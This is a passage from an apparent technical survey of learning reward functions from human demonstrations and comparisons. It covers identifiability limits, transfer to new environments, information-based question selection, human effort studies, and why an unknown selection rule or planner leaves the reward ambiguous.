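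Skalse and colleagues warn that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Even if the form is right, asking the same question a thousand times would produce about 18 mistakes in one case and two or three in the other. Relying on that difference in practice would be unwise, because few people would answer the same question a thousand times, and even fewer would make independent mistakes while doing so.

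### When an ordering is not enough

In a fixed environment, most of the remaining ambiguity doesn't matter for finding the best policy. Skalse and colleagues find that optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy demonstrations are each sufficient to find it, as are noisy comparisons, but noiseless comparisons are not.

In an example from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022), an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the win were worth 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 on average, and the agent should take the safe action. In both cases, a person comparing outcomes ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, so no number of error-free comparisons can determine which action the agent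 should take, although one demonstration by an optimal person would.

The learner could also ask for preferences between gambles, which are probability distributions over trajectories, instead of between individual trajectories. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free answers determine the reward up to its scale, potential shaping that gives every starting state the same potential, and its values on unreachable transitions. This applies the classic result of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory to rewards.

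Knox and colleagues' second example is deterministic, and the problem is that the segments are too short. Suppose an agent can leave a building in one step that costs 10 or in two steps that cost 4 each. The two-step exit is better because it costs 8 in total. If the two steps cost 6 each, the total is 12 and the one-step exit is better. Someone comparing single steps gives the same answers in both cases, because 4 and 6 are both less than 10. Knox and colleagues prove that a person who judged segments by regret, meaning how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best available, would not leave these gaps.

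These examples limit a result that is more favourable to comparisons. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that, when rewards are weighted sums of features, unlimited error-free comparisons leave a strictly smaller set of possible weights than optimal demonstrations do. This is because, as with the coffee robot, a demonstration shows that the best route beats the others from the same start, while comparisons also rank the bad routes against each other.

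"Strictly" is slightly too strong, since both kinds of data would give the same information in a room with only two routes. More importantly, the proof treats a demonstration as one trajectory that beats other trajectories, so it doesn't cover the gamble, where the best action can have the worst outcome and a demonstration determines what comparisons can't.

All these results also assume that a single reward captures what the person wants. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets the person answer that two trajectories are incomparable, for example because one is faster and the other safer. In this model, unlimited answers determine the sum of the objectives. With two objectives, they also determine each one, except for which is which and how strongly the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many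 sets of objectives can fit the same answers.

### The constant that equal-length clips can't detect

Learners usually compare segments of equal length, which creates a further gap. Suppose two rewards differ by a constant *c* at every step. A segment of *n* steps then scores *cn* more under one than under the other. When the person compares two such segments, σ₁ and σ₂, the extra amounts cancel:

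$$\Big(\sum_{\sigma_1} r+cn\Big)-\Big(\sum_{\sigma_2} r+cn\Big)=\sum_{\sigma_1} r-\sum_{\sigma_2} r.$$

Without discounting, the probability of each pick is the same for every *c*, with or without noise, so the data provide no evidence for one value of *c* over another.

The agent's behaviour, however, can depend heavily on *c*. Knox and colleagues describe a grid world in which every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every step changes the reward to +1, and the best policy is then to never reach the goal. Suppose each of the coffee robot's steps covers a metre and *k* is 3. Adding 2 per step changes the scores of routes A, B and C from −10, −6 and −9 to −2, 6 and 9. The robot now prefers the longest route, and would score even higher if it kept walking forever and never delivered the coffee.

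The constant is harmless if every trajectory from a given state has the same length, because it then adds the same total to each. Christiano and colleagues made their tasks a fixed length, as many others have done since. Knox and colleagues suggest that researchers may do this partly because the method works badly otherwise. The constant is also harmless for a language model if a whole answer counts as one step, because every episode then has the same length.

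*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a fix for tasks that can end at different times. It extends clips past the end of the task with imaginary steps whose reward is fixed at 0. Suppose one ten-step clip reaches the goal after four steps and another never does. Adding a constant *c* to the reward for every real step then adds 4*c* to the first clip and 10*c* to the second. The constant no longer cancels when the clips are compared, so the preferences carry information about *c*. In Knox and colleagues' grid worlds, learning from summed rewards performed extremely badly without this fix, whether the preferences came from people or from a program.

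Demonstrations don't have this problem when the person is free to keep walking instead of going to the goal. Someone who earned a point for every step would have kept walking, so a single successful trip to the goal rules out the worst values of *c*.

### Using the reward in another environment

The remaining ambiguity does the most harm when the robot uses the learned reward somewhere new. For example, three different rewards for a near step can have the same average when the chance of a spill is 10%, but different averages in a new room where a bumpier floor raises that chance to 50%.

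| Reward for a near step | Average at 10% | Average at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| −30 for a spill, 0 otherwise | −3 | −15 |
| −3 either way | −3 | −3 |
| +15 for a spill, −5 otherwise | −3 | +5 |

Demonstrations in the old room cannot distinguish these rewards, yet under the third reward the robot would seek out the laptop in the new room. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that for any true reward $R_1$ and any numbers *L*(*s*, *a*), there is a reward $R_2$ with the same averages as $R_1$ in the old environment. In the new environment, the average of $R_2$ is *L*(*s*, *a*) for every state and action where the probabilities of the next state have changed. The proof solves two equations for each such state and action, one for the old average and one for the new. A solution always exists because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

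The result applies to any data that the learner could have computed from the average value of each action, which includes both optimal and Boltzmann-rational demonstrations. It shows that the data alone can't guarantee successful transfer, which therefore depends on the learner's other assumptions. It doesn't show that transfer usually fails. If the chance of a spill rose only from 10% to 11%, a near step could still average +5 in the new room, but only with a reward of 717 for a spill and −83 otherwise. A learner that prefers moderate rewards would never choose such extreme ones.

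One such assumption is that the reward depends only on the state and action. This rules out redistribution, so the theorem no longer applies. But the assumption is a claim about what the person cares about, and it is false of someone who minds spills but doesn't mind near steps themselves. Even when it is true, the learned reward may not transfer to a new room. It may contain a shaping term that cancels out given where actions lead on average in the old room, but not when the same actions lead somewhere else.

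Selections have an advantage here because a person comparing two recordings can see whether the coffee spilled. Unlimited noisy comparisons would therefore rule out the second and third rewards in the table. The only ambiguity left among reachable transitions would be potential shaping, which doesn't change which policies are optimal in any environment. The learned reward would therefore transfer to any room that has the same discount factor and only transitions that were reachable in the old one.

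Neither kind of data can reveal a part of the reward that doesn't affect the choice between trajectories in the old environment. For example, if every route through a room has the same number of near steps, the routes differ only in length, and choices among them don't reveal *k*. Larian and colleagues state this in terms of the feature differences between possible trajectories. If a second environment has a kind of difference that the first lacks, even unlimited ideal feedback in the first leaves rewards that feedback in the second could rule out. In one of their examples, two small grid worlds have the same features but different layouts, and a reward learned in one transfers to the other but not vice versa.

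### Combining environments and kinds of data

The natural remedy is to collect data in more than one environment. Demonstrations at a 10% chance of a spill show that a near step has an average reward of −3. If demonstrations at a 50% chance show an average of −15, then only a reward of −30 for a spill and 0 otherwise fits both. According to Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that combining environments reduces the ambiguity of demonstrations.

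The environments have to differ in the right ways, so choosing them carefully helps. The method in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) first cycles through the available environments to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then chooses the ones that will most reduce the remaining uncertainty. It needed significantly fewer demonstrations to learn a transferable reward.

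Larian and colleagues choose both the environments and the questions to ask in them. They tested this on 50 grid worlds with the same reward but different layouts, holding back ten for evaluation. The learned rewards gave optimal behaviour in the held-back worlds, whether the feedback was demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or emergency stops. Spreading the same number of questions evenly at random did substantially worse. However, their program uses the true reward to select the feedback, so the experiment shows how few well-chosen examples could be enough, but not how many a learner would need if it had to find good questions itself.

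Combining two kinds of data from one environment helps only if each kind can separate rewards that the other can't. Skalse and colleagues prove that the combination is then strictly more informative than either kind alone. This is true of error-free comparisons and optimal demonstrations in the gamble, where comparisons show that winning is better than playing safe and a demonstration shows whether the gamble is worth taking. Equal-length clips and demonstrations can also complement each other, since comparing the clips can't reveal a constant added to every step's reward, and a demonstrated trip to the goal limits what that constant can be. But with unlimited data, Boltzmann-rational demonstrations would add nothing to noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, which already determine everything the demonstrations do. Skalse and colleagues think most kinds of data have similar ambiguities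 in a fixed environment, and they see more promise in varying the environment.

### Acting on a reward that is still uncertain

Often no more data are available and the agent has to act anyway. Most methods pick one reward that fits the data, more or less arbitrarily, and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that these methods don't estimate how much could go wrong. They also criticise Skalse and colleagues' test because it fails whenever two tied rewards lead to different policies, even if the difference in return is tiny.

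Their alternative is to consider every reward that fits the data, which they call the feasible set, and choose the policy whose worst loss over that set is smallest. If *F* is the feasible set and *L*(*r*, *x*) is the loss from policy *x* when the true reward is *r*, they compute

$$\min_x\;\max_{r\in F}\;L(r,x).$$

They call this number the uninformativeness of the data for the task. It lets us compare kinds of data by how much could still be lost on the task. Suppose the coffee robot knows that *k* is at most 5, has seen demonstrations of route B, and must commit to one of the two routes in the other room. Together, the known limit and the demonstrations mean that *k* is between 1 and 5. The short way could lose up to 3 points and the long way at most 1, so the robot goes the long way, and the uninformativeness is 1. If error-free comparisons show that *k* is above 2.5, the long way is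 certainly best and the uninformativeness is 0.

The calculation is often hard for larger problems. The efficient algorithm in the same paper only estimates how much better one policy is than another.

The worst case also depends on the limits placed on *k*. If *k* had to be between 1 and 2.5, the short way could lose at most 0.5 and the long way could still lose 1, so the coffee robot would choose the short way. With no upper limit on *k*, the possible loss from the short way would be infinite. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, therefore prefer to minimise the average loss over a bounded part of the feasible set. A policy's expected return is linear in the reward, so the policy with the lowest average loss is the best policy for the average reward, or centroid. If every *k* between 1 and 5 is equally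 likely, the robot can plan as if *k* were 3.

Averaging still requires deciding how to weight the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli show that the obvious choice, treating all rewards with values between −1 and 1 as equally likely, makes some policies more likely than others to be optimal before any demonstrations are observed. They propose weightings that avoid this bias and derive formulas for the resulting centroids, which a learner can estimate from recorded demonstrations alone.

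## How much one answer tells and what it asks of the person

How much a learner gets from each answer makes no difference with unlimited data, but it matters a great deal when data is limited, as do the time and effort each answer requires of the person.

### Measuring an answer in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If something has possible outcomes with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, its uncertainty, or entropy, is

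$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i.$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 95% of the time has an entropy of about 0.29 bits. A comparison has two possible answers, so its entropy is at most 1 bit, and the robot can't learn more than that from it. White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, count this as a key weakness of comparisons. The person can't indicate how much better the winner is or say that both options are bad. Adding options raises the limit slowly, since a pick from *K* options carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits, or 2 bits for picking the best of four.

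Most answers fall short of the limit, because the robot can partly guess the answer in advance and because people make mistakes. The expected information about *k* allows for both:

$$I(k;\text{answer})=H(\text{answer})-\mathbb{E}_k\big[H(\text{answer}\mid k)\big].$$

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about which answer the person will give. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the robot knew *k*, because the person answers inconsistently.

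Suppose the coffee robot considers *k* = 0.5 and *k* = 3 equally likely and asks the person to choose between routes A and B. It predicts a 63% chance that the person picks B, so the answer has an entropy of 0.95 bits. Given *k* = 0.5, the entropy would be 0.84 bits, because the two routes are only one point apart and the person often picks the worse one. Given *k* = 3, it would be 0.13 bits. The average of these is 0.48, so the answer provides 0.95 − 0.48 = 0.47 bits of information about *k* on average, almost half of the robot's initial 1 bit of uncertainty.

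The robot would learn nothing about *k* from a question about B and C, because its uncertainty about the answer is 0.28 bits whether or not it knows *k*.

A demonstration with all three routes available gives 0.46 bits of information, slightly less than the well-chosen question about A and B. This is because the person ends up on route C about 3% of the time, and C is weak evidence about *k*. If the person finds the robot hard to steer (β = 0.5), a demonstration gives only 0.20 bits, less than half as much.

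### Where a demonstration tells more

This result depends on the robot having little to learn in the room. It has one unknown with two possible values, and the person in effect makes one decision, whether to pass the laptop or go around it.

Suppose instead that the robot has to go down a long corridor past ten objects, such as a laptop, a sleeping cat and a pile of papers. Each object has its own penalty, which is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3, and at each one the person can squeeze past or take a detour, with the same costs as routes A and B. A demonstration now consists of ten decisions that provide 0.47 bits each, or 4.7 bits in total. A comparison between two whole trips still gives at most 1 bit. The robot would need at least five comparisons to learn as much, and ten if each pair of trips differed at only one object.

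The demonstration's many decisions help only because there are many unknowns. If all ten objects were laptops with the same *k*, the same demonstration would give about 0.99 bits, since there would be only 1 bit to learn.

A language model that learns to write one person's emails has to pick up their tone, their usual length, how they open and close, and much else. An email of a few hundred words records a few hundred choices, and with Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a single token could carry up to 17 bits. Most of that capacity goes to grammar and subject matter, which reveal little about the writer's preferences, but the remaining capacity is still much larger than that of a single comparison.

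Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, tested how much this matters. Their method, DITTO, first fine-tunes the model briefly on a handful of demonstrations. Then, like the algorithm that Zeng and colleagues describe, it repeatedly generates artificial comparisons in which the person's answer is preferred to the model's. It also ranks the model's later answers above its earlier ones, and trains the model on all these pairs with DPO.

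One of the researchers supplied four demonstrations and also judged 500 pairs of answers from Mistral 7B, a small open model released in 2023. DITTO with the four demonstrations did better than DPO with all 500 comparisons, even when the pairs came from a model already trained on the demonstrations. Those pairs helped DPO more than pairs from the ordinary model, which never brought it close to the researcher's style.

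The main reason is probably that the person can choose only from the options shown. If the model has never written anything like the person's emails, both options in every pair are wrong in much the same way, and the person's pick shows only which is less wrong. A demonstration gives the learner an example of the right style immediately. An agent can learn a backflip from comparisons by gradually improving on its best attempts, but the model in this test drew its pairs from a fixed source.

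The comparison of four against 500 is a single result from one person, who also helped design the method. The program didn't choose its questions based on how much it would learn from them. A newer model might also need fewer comparisons if it wrote a wider range of styles to choose from.

The broader test of DITTO provided stronger evidence but didn't include comparisons as an alternative source of data. Sixteen people each wrote four emails, with drafts from GPT-4 that they could edit or ignore, and then judged new emails without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO's emails won 68.8% of their match-ups, compared with 55.5% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same four emails and 46.9% for GPT-4 with a prompt that the participant had written and refined. In separate tests with GPT-4 as the judge, the benefit of extra demonstrations shrank quickly. Going from one demonstration to three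 raised the win rate by 12% in relative terms, and going from three to seven added only 3 or 4 points.

### Choosing what to ask

A learner has little control over what a demonstration reveals, but it can choose which comparisons to ask about, which is called active learning. This choice matters a lot because the answer to a comparison can provide anywhere from 0 to 1 bit of information. Finding the best sequence of questions is generally intractable, so programs usually choose the best next question, update their estimate of the reward with the answer, and repeat.

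An older rule for choosing, volume removal, treats the robot's beliefs as a volume of candidate rewards. After an answer, each candidate keeps a share of its weight equal to the probability that a person with that reward would have given the answer. The rule picks the question that is expected to remove the most weight. With two options, this means choosing the question with the largest value of

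$$1-P(\text{first})^2-P(\text{second})^2,$$

where the probabilities are the robot's predictions of the answer. The value is highest, at 0.5, when the robot thinks each answer is equally likely.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a basic flaw in this rule. If the robot shows the same trajectory twice, the person picks each copy half the time whatever their reward is. Every candidate loses half its weight, which is the most the rule can achieve, but the candidates' relative weights don't change, so the robot learns nothing. They proved that this useless question always maximizes volume removal. They conclude that the rule has worked in practice only because the search for the best question usually stops at one that scores lower.

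Their alternative is to choose the question with the highest expected information, using the formula above. The coffee robot's possible questions compare as follows.

| Routes shown | Robot's uncertainty about the answer | Person's own uncertainty | Expected information | Volume removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| A and C | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
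| B and C | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.09 |

The last two columns agree in the middle rows by coincidence. A robot using volume removal would show route A twice. The pick of C over A was the strongest single piece of evidence about *k* earlier, but the robot expects to see it only 37% of the time, and on average asking about A and C is worth the same as asking about A and B.

Volume removal can also produce questions that are very hard to answer. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast a person wants it to move, when any speed from 0 to 10 m/s is equally likely. Splitting the range in half leads it to ask whether the person would prefer 4.9 or 5.1 m/s. Nobody could tell these apart, so the answer would be close to random. Asking about 2 or 8 m/s splits the range at the same point, and most people would find it easy. Maximising expected information automatically favours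 the second question, because it subtracts the person's uncertainty about the answer.

In simulations and a study with a real robot, Bıyık and colleagues found that this rule learned faster and that people rated its questions easier. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), which is mainly about combining demonstrations with comparisons, reports a further test in which each participant answered 30 questions, 15 from each rule, in tasks that included simulated driving and a physical robot arm. Choosing questions by expected information again led to significantly faster learning. It also reduced wrong answers, especially to the early questions.

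If a program plans only its next question, asking three times as many questions as the best possible sequence guarantees at least 95% of the information that sequence would have given. This holds when the questions come from a finite list and the program computes its probabilities exactly.

The same approach provides a rule for when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for each question, such as the time it takes to answer, from its expected information. The robot stops when no question's expected information exceeds its penalty. If the person keeps picking B over A, the expected information from asking again falls from 0.47 bits to 0.38, then 0.18, then 0.06. With a penalty of 0.1 bits per question, the robot should stop after the third answer. The hard part is expressing a person's time in bits.

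All these calculations assume the robot has the right selection rule. With the wrong one, it would still calculate an expected gain of 0.47 bits from the question about A and B, and it would assign high confidence to what it learned.

### How many comparisons a learner needs

An agent that learns from comparisons gets much less information than one that receives a numerical reward after every step. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) proved in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that this needn't make learning much harder under certain assumptions.

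They put a program between the person and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The program supplies the rewards that the algorithm needs.

1. It records one trajectory from an agent acting at random, to use as a fixed reference.
2. It keeps a set of all the reward functions that are consistent with the answers so far.
3. When the algorithm needs the reward for a new trajectory, the program checks whether the functions in the set roughly agree on how much better or worse it is than the reference. If they do, the program returns that difference without asking anyone.
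4. If they disagree, the program asks the person to compare the trajectory with the reference many times. It works backwards from the proportion of picks to the difference in reward, using the link function, and then removes the reward functions that no longer fit.

The agent then needs no more practice in the environment than it would with a real reward. The number of questions is at most of the order of

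$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2 g^2},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here *d* measures how complex the set of possible rewards is (for a weighted sum of features, it is roughly the number of features), *g* is the error in the reward that the algorithm can tolerate, and α is the smallest slope of the link function. The amount of practice doesn't appear in the formula. An agent may need a million trips to learn a task, but once the program has pinned down the reward, it can score the remaining trips by itself.

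The assumptions are demanding. The true reward must be in the set the program starts with, and the program must know the link function. Wang and colleagues show that with only two possible link functions, the best policy can be impossible to determine. The link function must also have a minimum slope. This rules out people who never make mistakes, for the same reason that error-free comparisons failed in Knox and colleagues' gamble.

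The minimum slope also hides a large number. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, work out its size for the Bradley-Terry model. If each step has a reward between 0 and 1 and a trip has *H* steps, then

$$\frac1\alpha=2+e^{H}+e^{-H}.$$

This number is about 5 for a trip of one step and about 22,000 for a trip of ten. The bound on the number of questions includes its square, about 485 million for ten steps. When one trip is 10 points better than another, the person picks the worse one only about once in 22,000 times, so telling a 10-point gap from a 9-point gap takes a huge number of answers.

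This is a worst-case limit, and a sensible learner would rarely need to measure such a gap. But Wang and colleagues' program compares everything with a random trajectory, and those comparisons become increasingly one-sided as the agent improves. Wu and Sun instead compare a trajectory from the latest policy with one from the policy before it. They advise against taking both from the same policy, since a policy that has nearly settled down produces two nearly identical trajectories.

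Their program also queries the person only when its uncertainty about the difference in reward between the two trips reaches a threshold. It measures this uncertainty by drawing pairs of reward functions at random from its current distribution and averaging how much their estimates of that difference disagree. Raising the threshold means fewer questions but more reward lost while the agent learns, and Wu and Sun prove that their trade-off between the two is close to the best possible. Their guarantee still depends on the slope of the link function.

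Both results compare learning from preferences with learning from a known reward, so neither shows how many comparisons it takes to match one demonstration. They do show that the number of questions a learner asks can be far smaller than the number of attempts it makes, as Christiano and colleagues had already found in practice.

### Time and effort

In a study by White and colleagues, 20 people with no experience of the tasks trained simulated robots for 30 minutes by comparing pairs of short clips and for another 30 minutes by rating single clips as good or bad. They averaged 8.7 comparisons and 14 ratings a minute. Comparisons took more than twice as long as ratings when the robot was a running cheetah, mainly because the clips in a pair were often very similar. People found comparing more demanding and more discouraging, although they liked the two methods equally.

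A rating of good or bad also carries at most 1 bit, so the objection that a comparison provides only one bit applies equally to the ratings in this study. The advantage of ratings was speed, since people watched one clip instead of two. Agents trained on ratings did at least as well as those trained on comparisons.

Demonstrations take longer than comparisons, though perhaps not by as much as one would expect. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, had 12 people teach a real robot arm to carry a mug by taking hold of the arm and moving it. Each demonstration took about 15 to 17 seconds, not counting the practice beforehand. White and colleagues' participants needed about that long for two comparisons. The tasks were too different to compare the times exactly, but a demonstration that reveals several bits would easily be worth the extra time.

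The time is only worth it if the person shows what they care about. Merker and colleagues describe someone who concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't mind about the laptop or was just too busy with the cup. To represent this, they give each feature its own β. For the coffee robot, the probability of a demonstration becomes

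$$P(\tau)\propto \exp\big(-\beta_1\cdot\text{length}-\beta_2\,k\cdot\text{near steps}\big).$$

Only the product $\beta_2 k$ affects the data. A person with *k* = 3 who gives the laptop a sixth of the normal attention behaves exactly like an attentive person with *k* = 0.5, and more demonstrations of the same kind won't distinguish them.

Their program looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It then tells the person which feature is uncertain and asks for more demonstrations. In the study, three more demonstrations per task slightly improved the learned reward when the robot named the feature, and made it slightly worse when the robot gave no guidance. Most of this difference came from how the program used the demonstrations. After the robot named a feature, the program assumed the person was attending to it and gave the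 other features less weight. Without that adjustment, even the guided demonstrations made the reward worse.

### Asking about what the demonstrations missed

Asking for more demonstrations means going back to someone who has already struggled to show the feature. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot asks for comparisons instead.

The usual way to combine demonstrations with preference questions is to start from the beliefs the demonstrations produced, then ask the questions expected to give the most information. But if the robot has become confident about a feature the person was ignoring, it must use its first questions to undo that mistake. The new method edits the beliefs before asking anything. It keeps what the robot learned about features the person controlled well, discards what it learned about features the person neglected, and assumes that features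 irrelevant to the task have weights near zero. A language model judges which features those are. The robot is then most uncertain about the neglected features, so it asks about them.

In simulation, a robot arm carried a utensil near a stove or a cup of coffee near a laptop, after ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features. The edited beliefs led to 13.0% better behaviour than the usual method after five questions and 11.3% better after ten, averaged over all 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. These averages are a better guide to what a user could expect than the headline gain of "up to 30.8%", which is the largest in any combination and occurred after four questions in the stove scene.

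The robot can also explain which feature the demonstrations neglected and ask the person to focus on it. In the simulations, this helped at first, but the results later got worse when the demonstrations had neglected only one feature. A person who focuses only on distance from the laptop shows that more distance is better, but not how much extra height above the table that distance is worth.

Merker and colleagues then tested both ideas on 12 people, who each answered ten questions on each of two tasks under four conditions: with or without the edited beliefs, and with or without the explanation. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together than their separate effects would suggest. People found questions with an explanation easier and less work, but they didn't clearly prefer them, and some disliked having to ignore the other features.

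These results are encouraging, but the study simplified the robot's task in two ways. The researchers told it which feature the demonstrations had neglected, so it couldn't get this wrong. They also told the participants the goals and showed them three good trajectories. The study therefore measured how well people could convey a goal they had been given, which may be easier than working out and conveying their own.

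The researchers also compared the effort of answering questions with that of giving demonstrations. They measured perceived workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire, and took the demonstration figures from the 12 people in their earlier study.

| Average score | Comparisons with explanations | Hand-guided demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 |
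| Workload without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 |

Only the difference in physical demand was statistically significant, as might be expected when one group clicked on videos and the other pushed a robot arm around. Physical demand accounted for most of the reduction in overall workload, and there was little sign that comparing trajectories took less thought than demonstrating them. With 12 people in each group, a moderate difference in either direction could easily have gone undetected. The groups also did different amounts of teaching before filling in the questionnaire, with 20 comparisons in one study and six demonstrations plus practice in the other.

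Comparisons had another drawback that the questionnaire couldn't measure. The participants watched simulated trajectories because a real robot arm might move dangerously while carrying out an arbitrary option. Filtering out the dangerous options would have made the real arm safe to use, but a reward model trained without examples of bad behaviour tends to score it too highly.

### Doing one thing and wanting another

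So far, the assumption has been that a careful demonstration shows what the person wants the robot to do. Basu, Yang and colleagues tested this for driving in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018). Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile course in a simulator. In a later session they rode as passengers while the simulated car drove parts of the course in four styles: aggressive, defensive, their own and another participant's. The researchers didn't tell them that one of the styles was their own, and changed the scenery and the order of the tasks so that they wouldn't recognise it. After each ride, the students rated how much they would like the car to drive that way every day and how similar the style was to their own.

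Most people preferred a more defensive style than their own. They also tended to believe that the style they liked best was their own, but the style they thought was theirs correlated little with how they had actually driven. Many would presumably have said yes if asked whether the car should drive as they do, and would then have disliked the result.

More demonstrations can't correct this kind of error, because they only give the robot a more precise estimate of how the person drives. Suppose someone regularly squeezes past the laptop with their own coffee but would hate to see a robot do it. After a single demonstration of route A, the coffee robot's belief in *k* = 3 drops from 50% to 2%. If the person instead chooses between recordings of the robot on routes A and B, their choice is at least about the robot's behavior.

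The study was small, nearly all its participants were under 25, and a projection screen can't reproduce the danger or physical sensation of being in a car. Participants also rated whole rides lasting several minutes. If a learner shows people clips of one or two seconds, they may judge those clips differently from a whole ride.

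## Why an unknown selection rule hides the reward

So far the coffee robot has known how the person gets from a reward to a pick. Suppose now that it doesn't. It shows the person routes A and B, and the person picks B. If the person follows the usual Boltzmann-rational rule, the robot's belief in *k* = 3 rises from 0.5 to 0.785, as before. But perhaps the person misread the instructions and is marking the route they want the robot to avoid. They then follow the reverse of the usual rule, and the worse a route scores, the more likely they are to pick it. Under this rule, someone with *k* = 3 picks B only 1.8% of the time, and someone with *k* = 0.5 picks it 73.1% of the time. The robot's belief in *k* = 3 should fall to

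$$\frac{0.018}{0.018+0.731}\approx 0.02.$$

If the robot considers both rules equally likely, it learns nothing about *k*. Averaged over the two rules, the probability that the person picks B is one half whatever *k* is, so its belief stays at 0.50.

### What more picks can settle

Asking the same question again does help, because each combination of *k* and rule predicts a different rate.

| *k* | Rule | Chance of picking B over A |
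|---|---|---|
| 3 | Usual | 98.2% |
| 0.5 | Reversed | 73.1% |
| 0.5 | Usual | 26.9% |
| 3 | Reversed | 1.8% |

After ten picks of B in a row, the robot assigns a probability of 0.95 to *k* = 3. The routes are 4 points apart if *k* is 3 and only 1 point apart if it is 0.5, so the robot can infer *k* from the person's consistency, even if it starts out unsure which rule they follow.

This works only because the robot is certain of everything else about the reward, including that extra distance is bad. Suppose it also considers the reversed reward, −*R*, which would belong to someone who enjoys long routes and likes passing close to laptops. If that person also picks in reverse, the probability that they choose option *c* from menu *C* is

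$$\frac{e^{-(-R(c))}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{-(-R(c'))}}=\frac{e^{R(c)}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{R(c')}}.$$

Reward *R* with the usual rule and reward −*R* with the reversed rule predict the same answers to every question the robot could ask, because the minus signs cancel. No number of picks can therefore change the odds between them. If the robot started with equal odds, its average reward for every route is zero and it has no reason to prefer any of them. If it wrongly settles on −*R*, it will look for the worst route available.

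Potential shaping also survives unlimited data, but it leaves the best policy unchanged. Reversing the reward turns the best policy into the worst.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) make the general argument about demonstrations in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward *R* and a planner *p*, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains everything about how the person makes decisions, including their biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the policy π, and a pair (*p*, *R*) fits the evidence if *p*(*R*) = π.

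For any policy π and any reward, there is a planner that maps the reward to π. One such planner returns π whatever the reward is.

The theorem assumes the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every state, so further observation can't help. Observing the person in many environments can't help either, because a planner that ignores the reward can return whatever the person does in each one. Such observations do remove much of the ambiguity when the learner knows how the person plans.

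The possible loss is large. Suppose the robot must choose between two actions, each with a reward between −1 and 1. It could lose up to 2 points by choosing the wrong one. If it tosses a coin, it loses at most 1 point on average, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss. More generally, for every policy there is a reward function under which that policy loses at least half of the most that any policy could lose.

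### Why simplicity is not enough

A planner that ignores the reward looks like a cheat, and the natural response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann test this by measuring the simplicity of a pair as the length of the shortest program that produces it. They then consider three pairs that fit any policy but are useless as accounts of what the person wants:

- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero everywhere
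- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward

Any program for a fitting pair becomes a program for π once it runs the planner on the reward, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than π. Each of the three useless pairs consists of π plus a few lines of code, so all three are about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

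A sensible account of the person is probably longer, because it has to state which of their actions are mistakes and how serious each one is. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes what people pay, but not how much of that price is due to bias. People from different cultures divide behaviour into preferences and errors differently, and the same person may divide it differently at different times. This part of the argument is a conjecture with mostly qualitative support.

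The result for the reversed reward is firmer. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward barely lengthens the program, so we can't use simplicity to tell a sensible reward from its opposite. Both results depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer is one character long. Armstrong and Mindermann consider only languages in which operations such as negation are short, which seems fair.

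Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone can't supply them. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, and he has been betting as if he does. Alice calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and be convinced by his confidence that he has the tens. In this hand, the two rewards are exact negatives of each other. They point out that even if we watched Alice play when she knew Bob's cards, we would interpret what we saw using assumptions we already hold about people.

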